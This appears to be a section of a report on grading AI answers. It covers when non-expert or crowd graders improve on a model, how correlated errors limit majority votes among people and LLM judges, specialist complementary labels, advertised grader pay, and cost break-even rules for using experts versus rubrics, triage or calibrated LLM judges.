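A grader who accepts every answer from a model is right exactly as often as the model is. Overruling the model pays off only if the grader rejects wrong answers much more often than right ones. Let m be the model's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the grader rejects, and r the share of its right answers that the grader rejects. The grader gains (1 − m) × c and loses m × r, so the grader does better than the model only if

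c / r > m / (1 − m)

| Model's accuracy | How many times as often the grader must reject wrong answers as right ones |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

This explains why people helped in one study and not in the other. The fact-checking model was right on 60.5% of the sentences it was unsure about. Crowdworkers working alone overruled 61.5% of its wrong ratings on these sentences and 28.7% of its right ones, a ratio of about 2.1. They needed a ratio of about 1.5 to improve on the model's accuracy. On the full set, where the model was right 87.7% of the time, they would have needed more than 7. Recchia and colleagues' participants needed a ratio of 3 and fell just short of it.

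A project may accept a lower overall score if passing a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Even then, the grader has to reject a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, or the rejections are no better than random.

Non-experts can reach a high ratio when someone breaks the work into checks they can do reliably. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out the theory for a person who can't follow a model's whole argument. Its example is a conference organiser deciding whether a schedule has any clashes. Comparing two entries is easy. If the schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, checking five different ones at random finds the problem 25% of the time, and checking all 20 finds it for certain if the organiser makes no mistakes. But each extra check is another chance to make a mistake. If the organiser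 mishandles 2% of checks and each mistake looks like a clash, a perfect schedule passes all 20 only 67% of the time.

This works for a schedule because the organiser knows the full list of requirements. For a medical or legal answer, an expert first has to write that list, as physicians do for HealthBench. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc tested their ideas only with models, so it is still unknown how reliably people carry out such checks.

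A tool also helps less when it has the same faults as the model it is checking. In Recchia and colleagues' study, GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the suggestions for testing them. A non-expert who uses one model to grade the answers of a closely related one will tend to accept the mistakes both make, and the models' agreement will look like confirmation.

AI tools can also mislead experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians who see skin complaints in their work each answered 16 questions with a model's support. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians' accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong.

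An easy precaution is to record people's verdicts before they see the model's. The ten people who used only the web were no more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's answers, but they reached their verdicts without seeing them. If their mistakes were also unrelated to the model's, the two would agree on about 62% of the two-option questions and be right on 89% of those. If a person just repeats the model's answer, the two always agree but are right only 75% of the time. Questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so the real gain would be smaller.

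A project can also test whether its non-experts improve on the tool's verdicts by including answers that it knows the tool misjudges. If the non-experts overrule the tool on those answers no more often than on answers it judges correctly, the project could use the tool alone and not pay for non-experts.

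## Combining many non-expert judgments

A single non-expert with a web browser often does no better than the model whose answers they check. A project can instead hire several non-experts and use the majority judgment. Whether this helps depends on how often each person is right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a majority vote does

Suppose an odd number of graders, n, each give a yes-or-no verdict. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

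P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), added up for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k graders out of n. Three graders who are each right 60% of the time can all be right (0.6³ = 0.216), or exactly two can be right (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). Together that makes 64.8%.

| Graders | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
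| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

Majority voting moves accuracy further from 50%, so it helps when individual graders are usually right and hurts when they are usually wrong. The gains are slow at first. If each grader is right 60% of the time, it takes about 65 graders for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

Graders who judge most answers correctly can still pass most of the wrong ones. Suppose each grader passes 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, because the wrong ones are fluent too. A majority of eleven graders then passes 99% of the correct answers, but also 75% of the wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are correct, the majority is right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for a single grader, even though it accepts more wrong answers. Requiring eight passes out of eleven instead of six would let through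 84% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. To find the best cutoff, a project needs some answers that it already knows to be right or wrong.

With more than two options, the most common choice can be right even when most graders are wrong. Suppose 34% of graders pick the correct option out of four, and 22% pick each wrong option. Among 400 independent graders, the correct option comes first more than 99% of the time. But if 40% pick one tempting wrong option and 34% still pick the correct one, the wrong option comes first about 99% of the time among 1,000 graders.

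The non-experts in the GPQA study averaged 34%, but that average doesn't show how well a crowd would do. If each person knew a different 12% of the answers and guessed the rest, 34% of them would pick the correct option on every question, and a large crowd would get nearly everything right. If everyone knew the same 12%, the crowd would be guessing on all the other questions and would score 34%, no better than one person.

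### When graders make the same mistakes

Most crowds fall somewhere between those two extremes. Statisticians describe the overlap with r, the correlation between two graders' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the graders always go wrong together. A positive r makes the average of n votes less stable than n independent votes would be. The number of independent graders that would give an equally stable average is

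effective number of graders = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 25 graders and r = 0.2, this is 25 / 5.8, or about 4.3.

| Graders hired | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

When graders' errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent graders can't exceed 1/r, however many a project hires. If each grader is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 25 independent graders would be right about 85% of the time. With r = 0.2, the majority would be right only about two-thirds of the time, roughly the same as with four or five independent graders.

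Graders' errors are correlated when the same answers are hard for everyone, or when everyone likes long, confident text, reads the same top search result, or asks the same model. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers on law and surgery all started from the same wrong answers, so a vote among them would probably have repeated many of GPT-4's mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated the overlap on a task that needs no special training, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. 100 people labeled each item. Ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which implies an r between about 0.08 and 0.16. Kohli counted a label as an error if it differed from the majority label, so a mistake that most people made would not have counted. On a specialist question, where a shared misconception is more likely, the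 real overlap could be much larger.

Replacing the people with several language models doesn't solve the problem. Nine models from seven companies were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges on the same datasets. On one dataset, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten LLM judges had an average r of about 0.2 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Correlated votes can also make comparisons misleading. In the same study, a statistical test that treated every vote as independent found a significant result in 79% of sampled panels, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair of answers once.

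A panel can outperform its individual judges even when their errors overlap. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it beat every individual judge. In contrast, Kohli's best judge matched or beat the full panel. Configurations built on models from the same family correlated at r = 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families, so adding a different model helped more than adding a new prompt.

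### Giving better graders more weight

A project that knows how accurate each grader is can count some votes more than others. If errors are independent and a grader is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the best weight for a grader with accuracy a is

weight = log(a / (1 − a))

If each vote is weighted by the natural log of the odds that the grader is right, a grader who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The first outvotes five of the second, whose weights add up to 2.03. A grader who is right 50% of the time gets zero weight, and one who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as weak evidence for "no".

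Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, estimated such weights from a small set of items that experts had labeled. The non-experts were anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on one language task and 3.4 on another, across panels of two to ten workers.

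Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 that needs no known answers. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer key.
2. Estimate each grader's error rates against that key, with separate rates for false acceptances and false rejections.
3. Work out again how likely each answer is to be right, giving more weight to the graders who now look reliable.
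4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The method can spot a careless grader, who disagrees with everyone, but it is much worse at spotting a lone expert. Suppose nine laypeople pass a fluent answer that recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, and a pharmacist fails it. The provisional key marks the answer as correct, so the pharmacist appears to be wrong. If this happens often enough, the pharmacist's vote will count for less than the laypeople's.

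Kohli tried the method on the panel of nine models. It scored 70.7% on one dataset, where a plain majority vote scored 72.0%, and 89.5% on another, where the majority vote scored 88.7%. Neither this method nor weights based on the known answers closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

### Where a few non-experts match an expert

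Snow and colleagues collected ten non-expert labels for every item in five tasks. In one task, the non-experts rated 100 news headlines for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and how positive or negative they were overall. Six experts had rated the same headlines. On average, the combined ratings of four non-experts agreed with the experts as well as a single expert did.

The number of non-experts needed to match one expert averaged four but varied widely by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten were not enough.

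On another task, in which non-experts chose which sense of "president" a text used, the majority vote differed from the expert label in one of 177 cases. In that case, the crowd had voted nine to one against the label, which turned out to be wrong.

People often hire crowdworkers because of these results, but Snow and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that non-experts would find natural and could learn. Almost anyone who reads English can tell whether a headline is sad, for example. In the majority-vote formula, this means that most of the graders were each more than 50% likely to be right.

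Recent work finds similar results for everyday labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), paid annotators fluent in German judged TikTok comments for hate speech after passing a qualification test. A domain expert who relabeled 120 comments agreed with the crowd's majority 88.3% of the time, and 96.3% of the time when the crowd was unanimous. The expert's average kappa with individual annotators was 0.65, while the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.47. The annotators' errors were thus partly independent, which is when voting helps.

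### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

Judging whether a news story is true comes closer to checking a specialist answer. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. A crowd of 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk rated only the headlines and opening lines and did no research.

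The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. Ratings from a crowd of eight, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans who could see the publisher's name, correlated with the fact-checkers' ratings at 0.58. With 22 people, the correlation was 0.66. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small crowd can match professional fact-checkers.

That comparison makes the crowd look better than it was, because the 0.66 is a correlation with the average of three fact-checkers, which is easier to match than one person's ratings, while the 0.62 is between individual fact-checkers. If the fact-checkers' ratings were about equally spread out, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker. The crowd therefore probably agreed with the fact-checkers slightly less than the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

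The crowd also did worse where the professionals disagreed. When most fact-checkers had rated only one of two articles true, a large crowd rated that article higher at least 90% of the time if the fact-checkers had been unanimous on both, and between 74% and 78% of the time if they had split. Choosing people with more political knowledge, or more inclined to think analytically, roughly halved the number needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement, but did not significantly improve a crowd of 26.

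Sanderson and Tucker (2021), in *A Modest Ox*, describe a harder test by their research group. Each day, the group sent about 90 Americans popular articles that low-quality news sources had published in the previous 24 hours. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, according to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The table shows how often each kind of judge matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict.

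| Judge | Agreement with the fact-checkers' verdict |
|---|---|
| Crowds of ordinary people, simple vote | under 63% |
| Crowds with high political knowledge, simple vote | 64% |
| One professional fact-checker, compared with the others | 72.8% |

Machine-learning methods for combining the votes reached 68%, on a set of articles where a single professional scored 69.4%.

Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons for the different results. Many of Allen and colleagues' articles were months or years old, so the truth was already well established. Some came from mainstream outlets, whose stories the group had found easier for ordinary people to judge. Finally, one crowd read the headline and opening, while the other read the full article. The first reason matters most for specialist answers, since a layperson grading an AI's reply about an unusual drug interaction can't rely on having heard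 the answer before. In a later review, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) still argue for using crowds against misinformation.

### Judgments that take training

Crowds have done less well on judgments that take training. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three trained experts and a larger number of crowdworkers rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The ratings covered 21 qualities, such as whether a reply validated the person's feelings. Median agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.60 with the experts.

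The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. Averaging can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction. When a supporter replied that "we all wish things were different", the experts saw a dismissal of the person's feelings. One crowdworker agreed, but others took the reply as validation, understanding or encouragement to say more.

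In one set of conversations, crowdworkers fell short of the experts even after an hour of training. Kumar and colleagues also report that averaging the crowd's ratings did not close the gap. But one set had only one crowdworker per conversation and another typically had three, so this doesn't show what a panel of twenty could do. The people seeking support had also rated nine of the qualities, and on six of these the crowd agreed with them better than the experts did. Agreement with the people seeking support may be the more useful measure for a product meant to comfort people, although Kumar and colleagues suspect that they and the crowd were both simply being generous.

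Low agreement among crowdworkers can also come from carelessness. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts, crowdworkers and attentive non-experts applied the same written instructions to 20 texts, ten on which language models agreed and ten on which the models split. Experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first ten and 60% on the second, and the attentive non-experts followed much the same pattern. The crowdworkers agreed less on the first ten, and their agreement hardly fell on the second. With so few texts this is only suggestive, but it fits crowdworkers making many random errors, which a larger crowd can average out.

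In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), larger panels seemed to make up for junior raters' lesser experience. Experts and juniors sorted research pitches into four quality tiers. The experts' majority matched the recorded tier 41.6% of the time and the juniors' majority 40.8%, but juniors averaged only 36.1% in panels as small as the experts'. That gap is small, and even the experts did badly on a task where guessing would give 25%. Each figure is based on about 100 pitches, so it could easily be off by several points, and agreement within both groups was barely above chance.

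Laypeople in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* hardly distinguished between AI models that physicians clearly told apart. But they rated how trustworthy, understandable and useful the medical answers were, not whether they were correct, so their ratings don't directly test how well a lay vote would judge accuracy. None of these experiments had a crowd vote on whether specialist AI answers were right and then compared the result with a reliable answer key. The strongest evidence for crowds still comes from judgments of headlines, word meanings, hate speech and older news stories.

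### Specialists who each rule out one answer

Laypeople can't supply knowledge that none of them has, however many are asked, but specialists in different fields may each have part of it. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* that a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the problem isn't the heart. They propose a way to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgments.

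A set of diagnostic questions might offer four options per question, each option from a different specialty. For every question, a program picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is correct. The specialist's "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option, which Yin and colleagues call a complementary label. The researchers then count how often a model answering the same questions avoids the options that specialists ruled out.

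A model that is right always avoids that option. A model that is wrong has chosen one of the three wrong options, and there is a one-in-three chance that it is the one the specialist ruled out. With K options and a share q of ruled-out options avoided, the model's accuracy is therefore

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If a model avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

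Each "no", or complementary label, carries less information than a full answer. An equally precise estimate needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many for a 70% model on four options, but 71 times as many for a 20% model on 16 options. Yin and colleagues had this problem when they tested a model on matching Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries. Complementary labels alone gave an accuracy estimate of 10.8%, with a typical uncertainty of 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19.4%. Combining both kinds of label worked better. On US medical exam questions, the combined estimate was 91.9%, close to the 92.7% from the full answer key. The same signals were also good enough to guide an automatic search for better AI workflows.

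However, no specialist took part in these tests. The researchers produced every "no" from an existing answer key by having a program pick a wrong option at random. The results confirm the mathematics but don't show whether real specialists can meet its conditions.

One condition is that chance decides which wrong option the specialist rules out. Suppose a project lets specialists choose for themselves. For a model that is right on 70% of four-option questions, the estimate could then go badly wrong in either direction:

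| Which wrong option specialists rule out | Model avoids it | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random one | 90% | 70% |
| The most obviously wrong one, which the model never picks | 100% | 100% |
| The most tempting one, which the model picks whenever it is wrong | 70% | 10% |

Software can enforce the random choice, as Yin and colleagues recommend, but it can't prevent the specialists' mistakes. If they mistakenly rule out the correct option in 10% of the cases where the program asks about it, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right only 82% of the time, and one that is right 50% of the time appears to be right 47% of the time. The error is larger for the stronger model because it more often gives the correct answer that the specialist has wrongly ruled out.

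The options also have to divide neatly between fields. Many exam questions offer four heart conditions, or four numbers, which don't each belong to a different specialist. Even when the options do divide by field, as when chest pain could come from the heart, the lungs or anxiety, a careful cardiologist may be unwilling to rule out the heart without further tests. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and they point to statistical methods for some of these cases. They expect the approach to work for some open-ended problems, such as a software fault where each engineer can confirm that their own component isn't the cause.

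Even with perfect specialists, the method measures a model's accuracy over many questions and gives only weak evidence about any one answer. If a model is right 70% of the time on four-option questions and a specialist rules out one option the model didn't choose, the chance that its answer is right rises to 78%. Ruling out all three wrong options would settle the question, as long as the correct answer is on the list, but it would take three specialists for one question.

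## What expert judgment costs and where to spend it

Evaluators can use less expert time by asking specialists to rule out a single option or by leaving easy answers to a crowd. The savings depend on what experts charge and how long they take, and whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra mistakes do.

### What graders earn

AI companies often find specialist graders through platforms such as Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires contractors to write and grade training data. In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) summarises that report and also gives rates for physicists and software engineers. Angelo's *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (2026) found listings for finance experts on Mercor's job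 page in January. Each of the other rates below comes from a single listing: Mercor's *Healthcare Expert*, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a notice for doctorate holders on Mercor's site, and a cardiology post on ZipRecruiter.

| Grader | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 |
| Paediatric cardiologist | $180 to $400 |
| Condensed-matter physicist | up to $170 |
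| Healthcare expert | $150 |
| Finance expert | up to $150 |
| Software engineer | up to $120 |
| Biology or social science PhD | $60 to $70 |
| Generalist with a degree and some experience | $50 to $60 |

These are advertisements, and the top of a range is the figure most likely to attract applicants. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) notes that listings don't show how common such work is or how steadily contractors get it. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, which is roughly an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour.

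The $90 is the average contracted rate on Mercor's own site. Angelo reported a company figure of $86 in January, and EconoTimes gives an average of $110 for October. The averages may cover different months or count contracts differently, so a budget based on any of them could be off by a fifth or more.

A job board offers a wider view. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects rates from the platforms' public listings and calculates each platform's median. On 4 December 2026, the medians for roles in all countries were as follows:

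| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

The $400 offer to civil rights attorneys is nearly three times the highest platform median for law. Pay varies within each field partly because platforms recruit in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The median for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90.

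The company that buys the grades pays more than the grader receives. Sacra, which publishes research for investors, estimates that contractors get 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. If that share applied to every contract, a grader paid $90 an hour would cost the buyer $129 to $150 an hour.

Graders can also earn less than the advertised rate, because some platforms don't pay for training and meetings. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a language worker in Portugal on the platform Outlier estimated earning around $4 an hour after counting unpaid time, and a US worker estimated less than $5. These are individual estimates from language work, so they are weak evidence of what physicians earn.

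None of these sources compares graders' pay with their accuracy. A cardiologist charges more than a biologist mainly because a cardiologist can earn more elsewhere, so the higher rate is not evidence of more accurate grading.

### How long a grade takes

Time per grade varies far more than hourly pay. The table shows what the work in several of the studies described earlier would cost if every grader earned $150 an hour, the rate in Mercor's healthcare listing.

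| Task | Time | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Law professor chooses between two short answers (in trial runs) | 45 seconds | $1.88 |
| Attorney chooses between two pieces of legal work | 1.9 minutes | $4.75 |
| Physician compares two clinical answers on five measures | 2.1 minutes | $5.29 |
| Physician grades one whole answer | 4.0 minutes | $9.96 |
| Attorney scores one piece of work against a rubric | 4.7 minutes | $11.75 |
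| Physician grades six sentences of an answer | 7.7 minutes | $19.17 |
| Researcher ranks three long reports | 45–50 minutes | $113 to $125 |

The cheapest grades cost so little because the graders didn't look anything up. If a physician spent five minutes checking each of three claims, a $5.29 comparison would cost $37.50 more. Skipping such checks can cost more later, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam.

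Giving experts an AI tool doesn't necessarily make them faster. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that physicians who used GPT-4 in the trial of treatment decisions took longer than those who didn't.

### The cost of one study

Hwang and colleagues hired five specialists through the freelance platform Upwork, at an average of $31 an hour, to compare AI-written research reports. Ranking three reports took a specialist 45–50 minutes, which costs about $24.50 at that rate. Each ranking yields three pairwise comparisons, so one comparison costs about $8.

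That figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the three pairs aren't independent judgments. A specialist who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C.

The researchers also had a second specialist repeat each of these rankings to measure agreement. The two specialists' work on 200 questions took 300 to 333 hours and cost $9,300 to $10,300, or about $16 per pair. They agreed on only 55% of pairs, so a project that kept only the verdicts they shared would pay about $30 for each one.

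In the other part of the study, specialists graded each report on separate criteria before ranking the three. They marked irrelevant passages, rated coverage, checked the citations behind five to eight claims and rated four aspects of the writing. With one specialist per set of three reports, this took 90 minutes per set and cost $15.50 per pair. A second specialist would have raised the cost to $31 per pair.

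The detailed grades cost about twice as much as a ranking, but without them the researchers would have badly underestimated how well the LLM judge assessed coverage.

These 45 sets of three took 67.5 hours and cost about $2,100. All the grading cost between $11,400 and $12,400, excluding the follow-up experiments, the time specialists spent writing their own questions, and any platform fees. The same hours would have cost $33,000 to $36,000 at Mercor's average of $90 an hour, and at least $147,000 at the attorneys' advertised rate of $400. A university group can afford a study of this size when the graders are computer scientists on Upwork, but probably not when they are specialist lawyers.

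### The break-even rule

An expert is worth hiring when the errors avoided, multiplied by the loss from each error, exceed the extra cost. Let c be the cost of a label and a the share of labels that are right, with subscripts for the expert (e) and the non-expert (n). The expert pays off when the loss per error is greater than

break-even loss = (c_e − c_n) / (a_e − a_n)

Suppose a $2 label from a non-expert is right 60% of the time and a $25 label from an expert is right 80% of the time. At the advertised rates, $2 buys two minutes from a generalist and $25 buys ten minutes from a healthcare expert. The expert label costs $23 more and avoids 0.2 errors on average, so it is worth buying only if a wrong label does more than $23 / 0.2 = $115 of damage.

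The result is very sensitive to the accuracy gap, which is usually the number a project knows least about.

| Expert's lead in accuracy | Break-even loss per error |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | $115 |
| 10 percentage points | $230 |
| 5 percentage points | $460 |
| 2 percentage points | $1,150 |

If an expert grades no more accurately than a non-expert, the fee isn't justified, however large the loss from a wrong grade. The expert's advantage also depends on how the grades will be used. At Hannover Medical School, paying for the specialist instead of the least experienced resident would have gained the hospital nothing if it only wanted to rank the chatbot against its physicians, but perhaps a great deal if it wanted to block bad replies.

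The extra cost of an expert also depends on the field. Suppose a grader spends ten minutes on each answer and an expert is right five percentage points more often than a generalist. At the midpoints of Mercor's advertised ranges, a biology PhD costs $1.67 more per answer than a generalist, so the PhD is worth hiring if a wrong judgment would cost more than $33. A healthcare expert costs $15.83 more, which raises that threshold to $317. Academic science projects can therefore justify using experts for fairly minor decisions, while medical projects need more at stake.

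Estimating the loss is the hard part. A random mistake in one of thousands of training labels does little damage because the others outweigh it, but a mistake in an answer key recurs every time someone uses the test. If someone tests 50 models and each wrong grade costs $5, one wrong answer in the key costs $250, more than the $115 in the example. For the same reason, it makes sense to spend expert hours on keys and rubrics before individual grades.

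Passing a wrong answer and failing a right one also do different amounts of harm, so it can help to count them separately. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are wrong, that an expert catches 80% of those and a non-expert 40%, and that both fail the same small number of right answers. In every 1,000 answers, the expert catches 40 more errors for an extra $23,000, or $575 per error. If a newer model is wrong only 2% of the time, the expert catches eight more, at $2,875 each. Having an expert review every answer therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve, unless the remaining errors are the dangerous ones.

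### Experts write the rubric, others apply it

One way to save experts' time is to have them write the criteria for a good answer and let other judges check whether each answer meets them. In PRBench, LLM judges agreed with experts on whether answers met expert-written criteria about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Angelo describes Mercor's contractors similarly using detailed rubrics to grade financial memos and legal briefs.

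A rubric is expensive to write but cheap to apply. Suppose an expert spends two hours at $150 an hour writing one for a single question, and a generalist then spends $5 worth of time applying it to each answer. If grading by the expert costs $25 per answer, the rubric saves $20 per answer and pays for itself after 15 answers to the same question. On a test that 15 models each take once, the rubrics would break even, and each additional model would save $20 per question. A hospital that sees each question only once would lose money by writing a rubric for each one, although a general rubric for, say, all questions about drug doses could still save money.

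Rubrics also stay useful longer than grades. The superconductivity specialists' grades went out of date when the systems they graded did, but a lower-paid grader could apply a rubric for the same questions to next year's systems, as long as the science hadn't changed.

The saving has a drawback, because a rubric covers only what its writer foresaw, and a model that makes a new kind of mistake may meet every criterion. Hwang and colleagues' specialists found that human-written rubrics left out points that merged AI-written rubrics included, so part of the two hours may be better spent correcting a model's draft rubric.

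### Sorting easy cases and settling disputes

Non-experts can instead grade everything first and pass the doubtful answers to an expert. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the non-experts flag 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The expert then catches 80% of the flagged wrong answers and never marks a right one wrong.

| | Expert grades all | Expert grades flagged answers |
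|---|---|---|
| Answers the expert reads | 1,000 | 250 |
| Total cost | $25,000 | $8,250 |
| Wrong answers caught | 80 | 56 |

Sorting saves $16,750 and lets 24 more errors through, so it is the better choice if a missed error costs less than about $700. But the expert never sees the 30 wrong answers that nobody flagged, and these are likely to be the fluent, plausible ones. Sending the expert a random sample of unflagged answers would help estimate how many errors were missed. The sample would have to be fairly large, since 50 unflagged answers would contain only about two errors.

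A project can't simply ask non-experts which answers they are sure about and send the rest to experts, because the non-experts may be as overconfident as the novices in the biology study. Sorting answers this way is safer for everyday judgments, such as the hate-speech labels.

Disagreement between non-experts is a better signal than confidence for deciding when to use an expert. Two non-experts can grade each answer, with an expert deciding only when they disagree. If each non-expert is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 48% of answers. The average cost per answer is $4 + 0.48 × $25 = $16, and the final label is right 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 74.4% of the time. The next table adds the expected loss from errors to the price of the label.

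| Method | Price | Accuracy | Total if an error costs $50 | If it costs $130 | If it costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One non-expert | $2 | 60% | $22 | $54 | $82 |
| Two non-experts, expert settles splits | $16 | 74.4% | $29 | $49 | $67 |
| Expert alone | $25 | 80% | $35 | $51 | $65 |

Having the expert settle only disputes is the cheapest of the three options when an error costs between about $97 and $161. Below that range the expert isn't needed, and above it the expert should read everything. If the non-experts tend to make the same mistakes and split on only 30% of answers, the range narrows to $105 to $123. The calculation also assumes the expert does as well on disputed answers as on others, which is optimistic because answers that divide non-experts are often harder for everyone.

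Experts can also settle each other's disputes, as the tenth physician did in MedQADE. Goldfarb and colleagues at the company Forum AI send disagreements to a senior expert and use them to find flaws in their instructions. If raters keep disagreeing about one standard, the company rewrites the definition or changes the scale. When experts disagree for good reasons, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. Unlike a vote on a single grade, rewriting a bad definition saves money on every later grade.

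### Fitting an LLM judge to expert verdicts

An LLM judge can apply expert standards to far more answers than experts could read. The best-known example is GPT-4.1, the grader in HealthBench. OpenAI measured it by macro F1, the average of its scores for identifying met and unmet criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which means it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. A grader that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44, because physicians marked 77% as met and it would never identify an unmet one.

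Salinas and colleagues used an LLM judge to evaluate newer systems, and it ranked all of them above the law professors, but a judge biased toward AI prose would have done the same. Asking the professors to judge again might not have been very expensive, since 2,918 comparisons at 45 seconds each take about 36 hours, which comes to less than $15,000 even at $400 an hour. It may have been harder to get 16 contracts professors to agree to do it than to pay them.

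Goldfarb and colleagues describe in more detail how to fit a judge to experts:

1. Senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, discuss real AI answers in structured interviews. The company has spent several hundred hours on these.
2. A small internal team turns the reasoning that recurs into written standards with rating scales.
3. Other experts, mostly different people, use the standards to label a set of answers.
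4. Engineers adjust the judge until it reproduces those labels as reliably as the experts agree with each other, or stops improving. They may not change the standards at this stage, so the judge has to move towards the experts and not the reverse.

The company tested this on AI answers about the news. Two experts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality, and the judge's F1 against the experts' consensus was 0.81 and 0.97. On neutrality, the experts' alpha was 0.72 and the judge's F1 was 0.86. The judge did much better than leading models that lacked this preparation.

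Alpha and F1 aren't comparable, though, because only alpha corrects for chance. If 95% of sources were sound, a judge that approved every source would have an F1 of 0.97 for approvals. The actual judge scored highest on the measure where the experts' alpha was lowest, which is the pattern that lopsided labels produce. The evidence also comes from a company describing its own method, in a field where many readers could spot an unreliable source, so it is a weaker guide to grading a treatment plan.

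Bokov and colleagues applied the idea to medicine. Physicians rated AI second opinions on 110 published cases, and the researchers used the ratings to calibrate an LLM judge for each criterion. The judge then scored 3,040 reports on 190 other cases, written by eight models in two formats. At ten minutes per report, physicians would have needed about 500 hours to score them, which would have cost $76,000 at $150 an hour. The two sets of cases had to be separate because a judge can match the labels it was calibrated on without doing well on new ones.

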